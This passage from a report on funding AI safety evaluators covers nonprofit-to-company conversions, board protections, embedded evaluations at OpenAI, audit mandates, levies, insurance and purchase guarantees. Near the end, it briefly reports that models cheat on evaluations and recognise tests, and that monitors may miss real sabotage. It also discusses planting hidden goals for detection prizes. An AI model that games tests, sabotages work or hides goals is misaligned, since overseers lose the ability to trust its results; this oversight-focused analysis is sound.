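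It is hard to set a fair price for early research because there may be no comparable sales. If a valuer puts the property at $1 million and it later turns out to be worth $5 million, the shareholders gain the other $4 million, even if everybody acted honestly. Apollo could have given the non-profit shares as well as cash, so that charity would benefit if the research proved valuable, but it announced no such arrangement.

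Apollo had said since 2023 that it might become a company, and it says it was open about this with the foundations that supported it. The non-profit will spend its remaining money in line with its mission, possibly on building up the field of evaluation, but its exact future was undecided in January.

#### What the mission seats can block

Apollo reserved two board seats, the third and the sixth, for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January, and the sixth will exist only once it grows to that size. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, became the first mission director.

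The directors and shareholders of an American company normally both have to approve its sale, and a simple majority of the board is usually enough. Apollo has announced no special veto for the mission directors. If the usual rule applies, they need help to stop a sale:

| Size of board | Mission directors | Votes needed to approve a sale | Other directors they must persuade to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
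| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 of 4 |

They are more likely to block the sale with the larger board, because a three–three tie defeats it and they need only one ally among the other four directors. With either board, they lose if all the other directors want to sell.

A mission director without a veto can still demand to know why a buyer wants the company, ask whether the evaluations will continue, and vote against the sale without having to put the shareholders' profit first. These powers matter most when the other directors are undecided, and much less if a developer offers several times what the investors paid.

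A mission director also can't stop researchers from resigning to join a developer. California, where the largest developers are based, doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements. The board would probably have to approve a large licence-and-hire deal, but not individual hires. Apollo said it was still working on further protections.

### Luthien and an accelerator's requirement

Luthien's reasons for the same change were more practical. It had joined the second batch of Seldon Lab, which ran in San Francisco from January to April 2026. Seldon Lab is an accelerator that accepts only for-profit companies. Luthien also found grants too slow for the market it hoped to influence. Use of AI coding agents was growing and Luthien wanted to release products quickly, but it was still waiting for the American tax authorities to recognise it as a charity.

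An accelerator's rules can therefore determine an organisation's legal form before its founders know whether investors would back it. Seldon Lab's requirement makes sense for a programme that prepares companies to raise investment. It also means a team that joins for the advice and contacts ends up with shares that somebody can buy.

Luthien didn't have to value or buy any intellectual property, because its founders had assigned their work directly to the new company. It dealt with each of its earlier donors separately. Its founders cite Apollo as a model but have so far adopted weaker protections. The company's rules allow an outside body to elect a mission director, but Luthien has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. Both founders have signed pledges to uphold the mission.

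In the meantime, Luthien relies on its founders. Each of their shares has seven votes. If all other shares have one vote each, the founders keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. That protects Luthien from investors who want to sell against the founders' wishes, but not from a sale the founders want.

### Shares that can veto a sale

A company can issue one share whose holder must agree to any sale. The German search engine Ecosia has such an arrangement with the Purpose Foundation, which holds a small stake and a veto but has no claim on the profits. An evaluator could give a veto to a charity, with instructions to block a sale to any developer whose models the evaluator tests.

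The cost to investors depends on how often they expect the holder to block a sale. The fund in the worked example assumed a 30% chance of a $100 million sale and needed at least 20%, so it could tolerate the holder blocking at most one sale in three. Clear rules would help, because investors could see in advance which buyers the holder would reject. A holder free to reject any buyer would worry them more, even if it rarely did so.

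The holder also has to remain independent. Anthropic's founders jointly own a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. Each founder can give away 98% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing and still have a say in how the special share votes. In practice, no buyer could win a shareholder vote without the founders. But this lets the people who run the company decide on a sale, whereas an evaluator's customers would want somebody outside the company to decide.

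### Ownership by a trust or foundation

A foundation can hold enough votes to block a hostile sale of a company while other investors own most of the shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about three-quarters of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk with little more than a quarter of its capital. The other investors can still exit by selling their shares on the stock market. A young evaluator can give a foundation the same control, but it is too small to list, so its investors would have to rely on dividends or on the company buying back their shares.

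A trust can also have less power than its name implies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors to protect the company's public purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left, and considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety one. An evaluator that adopts the same structure should therefore check who can replace the trustees or change the rules. If shareholders can do either by vote, a buyer only needs to persuade them.

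### Capped and revenue-based returns

OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment in 2019 and removed such caps when it restructured in 2025. A cap reduces the reward for selling at a very high price, and any money above the cap can go to a charity. A cap of 100 times would change nothing in the worked example, where the best outcome returns 20 times the stake. The fund would invest only if the cap were at least 15 times. With a cap of 10 times, it would expect $10 million instead of $14 million.

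Even a low cap on investors' returns doesn't prevent a sale, and it may encourage one, since investors who have reached the cap gain nothing by waiting for the company to become more valuable.

A company can also repay investors from sales revenue, without being acquired. Suppose an investor provides $4 million and receives a tenth of the company's revenue until it has collected $8 million. If revenue is $10 million a year from the start, repayment takes eight years and the investor earns about 19% a year. If payments begin two years later, the return falls to about 12% a year.

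This works for a business that already has reliable customers, but poorly for a new one. In the worked example, 60% of companies fail. If those companies pay nothing and the rest pay in full, the investor gets back $3.2 million on average. To average the $12 million the fund requires, the investor would have to collect $30 million from each survivor. A firm with $10 million in revenue would need 30 years to pay that at the same rate. Mission-driven investors could accept much less, but even they would need 2.5 times their money from the survivors to break even.

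### Sharing equity among startups

Founders of several safety startups could put some of their shares into a common pool, so that each benefits if any of them succeeds. The American firm Pando Pooling has arranged similar agreements for baseball players, who promise to share part of their future earnings because only a few of them will become rich. With a pool, an evaluator's founders would have less to lose by publishing a report that put off a potential buyer.

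Suppose ten founding teams each own 60% of their company and put half of those shares into the pool. One company sells for $100 million. Its founders keep $30 million, and each of the ten teams, including theirs, receives $3 million from the pool. With the pool, the damaging report in the earlier example would cost an evaluator's founders $3.3 million on average instead of $6 million.

That is still a strong incentive to be lenient. If the other nine teams are also evaluators, the pool gives them a smaller one, because each stands to receive $3 million if a developer buys another member. The pool would work better if its members had different potential buyers, such as one evaluator and several companies that sell security tools to banks. But those companies' founders might reasonably doubt that they would gain from sharing with an evaluator that few firms can buy.

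## Paying for evaluations directly: fees, mandates, pooled levies and purchase guarantees

An evaluator with enough paying customers doesn't need an acquirer or a donor. Its customer might be the developer whose models it tests, a government, an insurer, or a fund that all developers pay into. Who picks the evaluator matters a great deal, because whoever picks it can drop it after a bad report.

| Model | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Status |
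|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fees | The developer being tested | The developer | In use |
| Legal mandate | The developer being tested | Usually the developer, within legal limits | Illinois SB 315 sets audits from 2028 |
| Pooled levy | All developers, through a common body | The common body | Proposed, with small voluntary funds in use |
| Public purchase | Taxpayers | A government agency | In use on a small scale |
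| Insurance | Businesses that want cover | The insurer, or the business from an approved list | In use for AI agents |
| Purchase guarantee | Governments or donors | Nobody, since any product that meets the standard qualifies | Used for vaccines |

### Developers as customers

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to take in embedded evaluators, outside testers with lasting access to a developer while it trains its models and uses them internally. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promise of "employee-like access" but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators got too little access or money, or if developers ignored their findings.

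OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) offers every outside assessor money, free use of the company's models, or both, and promises that payment never depends on the result. A year later, OpenAI made agreements with its first embedded assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Some assessors decline payment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment for the six-week project, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and desks. METR doesn't accept fees for risk assessments either.

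Embedded assessment is therefore an expense for these two non-profits. If Transluce sends three people who each cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, its donors will spend about $140,000 on the pilot, while OpenAI will get the assessment for little more than the cost of the computing.

Apollo and Goodfire are companies and can charge for evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. At the same $400,000 per person per year, the fee would have to be about $800,000 to cover staff alone. Goodfire's work may be the easiest of the four to turn into a lasting business, because it will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs and its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. It is also the least like an audit, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

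#### What the evaluators may publish

OpenAI's older contracts, excerpts of which it released in 2025, required assessors to get written approval before publishing. They also made the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract confidential, so an assessor needed OpenAI's permission even to tell readers what restrictions it had worked under.

The new terms are better on that point. Apollo may explain its conditions and limits publicly, and will publish two reports. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the removals affected the report.

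Information from conversations is harder for Apollo to use. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, for instance from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce has editorial control of its report but can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because a misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests, according to Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings and can act on them, but customers and legislators will not see them.

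#### Who controls access and renewal

OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on their requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and choose which employees Apollo may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

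With these limits, the assessors' access falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

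METR will study only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader study. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

Each pilot ends within months, so OpenAI can drop a critic without cancelling a contract, by not arranging another pilot. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because developers give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator also cannot safely hire permanent staff on the basis of a four-month project.

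OpenAI does have a reason to continue. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitment, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to independent assessments of its safety controls. But the accord is voluntary, so it makes demand more likely without guaranteeing it.

### Audits required by law

A legal mandate stops developers from ending evaluations altogether, though they may still change evaluators. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. A developer pays for its audit as a cost of complying with the law, much as a listed company pays its accountants.

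The income would depend on how many developers the law covers and how deep the audits go. A review of a developer's documents could take a few people a month or two. An audit as intensive as Apollo's pilot would cost about $800,000 in staff time, before computing costs and profit. Some tests also need expensive materials. Chris Canal of the evaluator EquiStamp told Axios that a single unpublished software vulnerability, which he would need for a harder test of hacking ability, can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, excluding the staff time to run the test.

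These three cases use assumed numbers of developers and prices:

| Case | Developers covered | Price of a yearly audit | Total yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Middle | 8 | $1.5 million | $12 million |
| High | 15 | $4 million | $60 million |

The low case would not have covered Redwood's spending in 2024, while the middle one would support about four organisations of that size. At ten times sales, Irregular would need $260 million in yearly sales to justify its reported valuation, and even the high case is less than a quarter of that. Big accounting and consulting firms would probably take some of the work. Prices could rise much further if the law required thorough audits, since the largest American banks pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year.

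A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, so the strength of the mandate depends on how strictly regulators define independence and whether they let developers use auditors they own.

#### California's two bills

California legislators have proposed giving developers a different reason to pay, namely legal protection. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

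Developers might pay far more for that protection than for a compulsory audit. If a developer expected to pay $50 million a year in claims, a certificate that cut the claims by a fifth would be worth up to $10 million a year. But the developer would be paying for the certificate and would prefer whichever approved body issued one most easily. The attorney general could have withdrawn a body's approval, so the scheme would have relied on that office noticing weak tests before they led to harm.

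AB 1405, also from 2025, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A register would make it easier for a bank to find a reputable auditor, but it would not bring in money by itself because it would not require anyone to order an audit.

### A pool that assigns evaluators

Developers could instead pay into a common fund, run by a body that chooses the evaluators and pays them. Suppose the levy is 0.02% of revenue:

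| Developer | Yearly revenue | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| A | $80 billion | $16 million |
| B | $60 billion | $12 million |
| C | $40 billion | $8 million |
| D | $20 billion | $4 million |
| Total | $200 billion | $40 million |

The body pays five evaluators $7 million each and spends the other $5 million on administration and repeat tests. It decides by lot which evaluator tests which developer. If an evaluator publishes a damaging report on A, A still owes its $16 million and the evaluator still gets its $7 million.

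The best evidence for this design comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to have their pollution measured by auditors they chose and paid themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

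The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pool. The repeat measurements may have mattered most. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but two careful evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. A body running a levy for AI evaluation would therefore need to keep some tests standard enough for others to repeat.

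#### The American audit regulator

The United States already has a levy that funds oversight of auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies pay most of the board's costs through a fee based on their stock-market value, and its budget was about $400 million in 2025. Each company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

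A similar levy on AI developers would fund inspectors who check the evaluators' work. That could discourage lenient reports, but it would not give a new evaluator any income. It might even raise an evaluator's costs, because the evaluator would have to keep records for the inspectors.

In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would choose which credit rating agency gave certain financial products their first rating. The final law replaced this with a study, and regulators never introduced the scheme. The AI Safety Fund, which gave Apollo a grant, is a weaker form of pooling because developers contribute voluntarily and can stop.

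A pool removes the pressure from fees, but a developer can still buy the evaluator. The founders in the earlier example would still lose $6 million on average by publishing a damaging report. The body running the pool would have to exclude evaluators that belong to a developer or are discussing a sale to one.

### Governments as customers

A government can pay for evaluations for its own use. The UK AI Security Institute tests models with its own staff and also buys work from outside. In its first year, Apollo Research had a contract with the institute to build tests for deception, and it also worked for AI developers (Apollo Research, 2024). The institute chose Apollo and paid it with public money, so no developer could cancel the contract.

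The amounts are modest. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety over three years, divided into six contracts. That averages roughly €0.5 million a year per contract, enough for one or two experienced researchers. Governments also change priorities, and a young evaluator may run out of money while waiting for officials to award a contract.

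The institute's Alignment Project, which funds research, started in July 2025 with about £15 million for grants of up to £1 million each, and the total had reached £27 million by February 2026. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Microsoft. It works partly like a voluntary pool, in which developers supply some of the money and a public institute leads the selection of projects. Because the institute leads the selection, researchers whose results embarrass OpenAI don't have to ask OpenAI for their next grant.

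These grants end with the project, so they can support a research team for a year or two but don't give it customers.

### Insurers who require tests

An insurer loses money if it covers an unsafe product, which gives it a reason to want accurate tests. The AI Underwriting Company, a startup that raised $15 million in 2025, has built a business on this idea. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers risks such as leaks of private data and harmful or unreliable behaviour. A business that sells agents pays to have them tested against the standard, and a good result helps it get insurance. Although the seller pays for the test, the standard comes from a company that wants insurers to avoid large claims.

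Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $20 million claim, and a test lets the business fix enough faults to halve that chance. The insurer saves an average of $200,000 a year on that business and can offer a lower premium to businesses that take the test. Several thousand such businesses would make a much larger market than the handful of developers that train the most capable models. These tests are closer to what security startups already sell than to catastrophic-risk evaluation.

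Insurance creates little demand for tests of catastrophic risk because every policy has a maximum payout. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage and its developer has $100 million of cover. A test that halves that chance prevents $50 million of damage a year on average, but it saves the insurer only $50,000. The insurer has no financial reason to order a $1 million test, even though the test would prevent far more damage than it costs. Legislators could require developers to hold far more cover, but insurers might refuse to provide it for a risk they can't estimate.

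### Purchase guarantees

A purchase guarantee is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, provided it meets set standards. The best-known example, called an advance market commitment, covered vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Drug companies had developed such vaccines for rich countries but had little reason to build factories to supply poor ones.

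Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion, and the scheme opened in 2009. It worked in four steps:

1. Experts set out what the vaccine had to do, including which strains it must protect against, and an independent committee decided whether a product qualified.
2. A company with a qualifying vaccine promised to supply a certain number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each.
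3. The fund added $3.50 a dose at first, which brought the price to $7 and helped pay for the factories.
4. Each company's share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much of the yearly target of 200 million doses it promised to supply.

A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target, could receive $225 million from the fund. At an extra $3.50 a dose, that money covered about 64 million doses, or a little over two years of supply. The company then had to keep supplying the vaccine at the lower price. Countries also had to ask for the vaccine, so a company could not collect the money for a product that nobody used.

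Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists who worked on the idea, wrote in 2020 that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They also noted that the vaccines were already at a late stage of development when the scheme began. The scheme is therefore good evidence that a guarantee can increase production, but weaker evidence that one can lead to an invention.

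#### Whether anyone could specify a safety product

Suppose governments promised to buy software that detects when an AI coding agent sabotages its work. They might require it to catch 95% of sabotage in a hidden set of examples and to raise a false alarm on no more than 1% of honest actions. If only one action in 100,000 is sabotage, software that just met this standard would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case it caught. The buyers would need to set a far lower limit on false alarms and test the software on millions of honest actions to check that it met the limit.

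AI models also change much faster than bacteria. A monitor that passes a test on 2026 models may fail on 2028 models, and companies competing for the money will learn to pass the test in ways that don't help elsewhere. According to Chan, models increasingly cheat on evaluations and recognise when they are being tested, so a monitor could catch staged sabotage but miss real sabotage. Sponsors could reduce the problem by paying a little each year, and only if the monitor passed a new test on the latest models. But that would make the promise of payment less certain, and vaccine makers built factories because the promise made to them was certain.

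A purchase guarantee suits narrow tools best, because engineers can write a fairly exact standard for something like a device that proves where a computation took place, or software that finds a known type of hidden instruction. They can't yet write one for an aligned model, because nobody knows which tests an AI more capable than its testers would have to pass.

Prizes have the same difficulty but can be simpler to run. In 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA paid $4 million to the winner of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws. The organisers had planted flaws in real programs, so they knew what the systems should find. Researchers could similarly plant a hidden goal in a model and reward whoever discovers it, although a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

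#### What a guarantee would need to pay

A guarantee pays only after development, so a startup still needs investors to cover that cost. In the worked example, the fund expected $8 million without a sale and needed $12 million. If the company had a 30% chance of meeting the standard, the guarantee would have to yield about $67 million in profit to make up the difference, the same as the sale price the fund needed. The sponsors would have to promise much more than that, because the company would also have to pay to make and support the product.

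DARPA dealt with the delay by giving seven small companies $1 million each to take part in its contest, before they had won anything. Sponsors of a safety prize could do the same, but somebody would have to choose the companies in advance, much as a grantmaker does.

### The first two years

Apollo Research's early finances suggest that paying customers arrive too slowly to fund an evaluator's launch. By the end of 2024, when it was 18 months old, Apollo was working with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British institute, and was starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft (Apollo Research, 2024). Few young evaluators could hope for better partners. Yet even after its startup grant, Apollo was looking for philanthropists who would regularly give at least $1 million, and fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time.

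Demand has grown since then, so a new evaluator might find paying work sooner. It would still have to hire people and build tests before anyone trusted it with an unreleased model. If it spent $2 million in its first year and $3 million in its second, and completed two $800,000 projects in that time, it would need another $3.4 million from grants or investors. A law requiring audits would not remove that gap, because developers would probably choose evaluators with a track record. A pooled fund could reserve some money for newcomers, and paying them in advance would help even more.

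Steady income would do more for an evaluator that has survived those years, but the income might still be too small to attract a venture fund. An evaluator that receives $7 million a year from the pool in the earlier example would be worth $70 million at ten times its yearly income, which is a generous multiple for a business that mostly sells its staff's time. The fund's 20% would then be worth $14 million. If that were the only good outcome, the fund would need an 86% chance of it before investing $4 million. A mission-driven investor who wanted to double their money would need 57%, and one who only wanted to break even would need 29%.

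The income could also attract a buyer that isn't a developer. In the earlier example, an evaluator that couldn't sell to a developer would have fetched only about $30 million. If reliable contracts made it worth $70 million on its own and an accounting firm valued it at $90 million, splitting the $20 million gain equally would give a price of $80 million. The fund could accept that price at a 30% chance of a sale. A developer might offer less than the accounting firm, because an evaluator it owned could lose the right to audit that developer.
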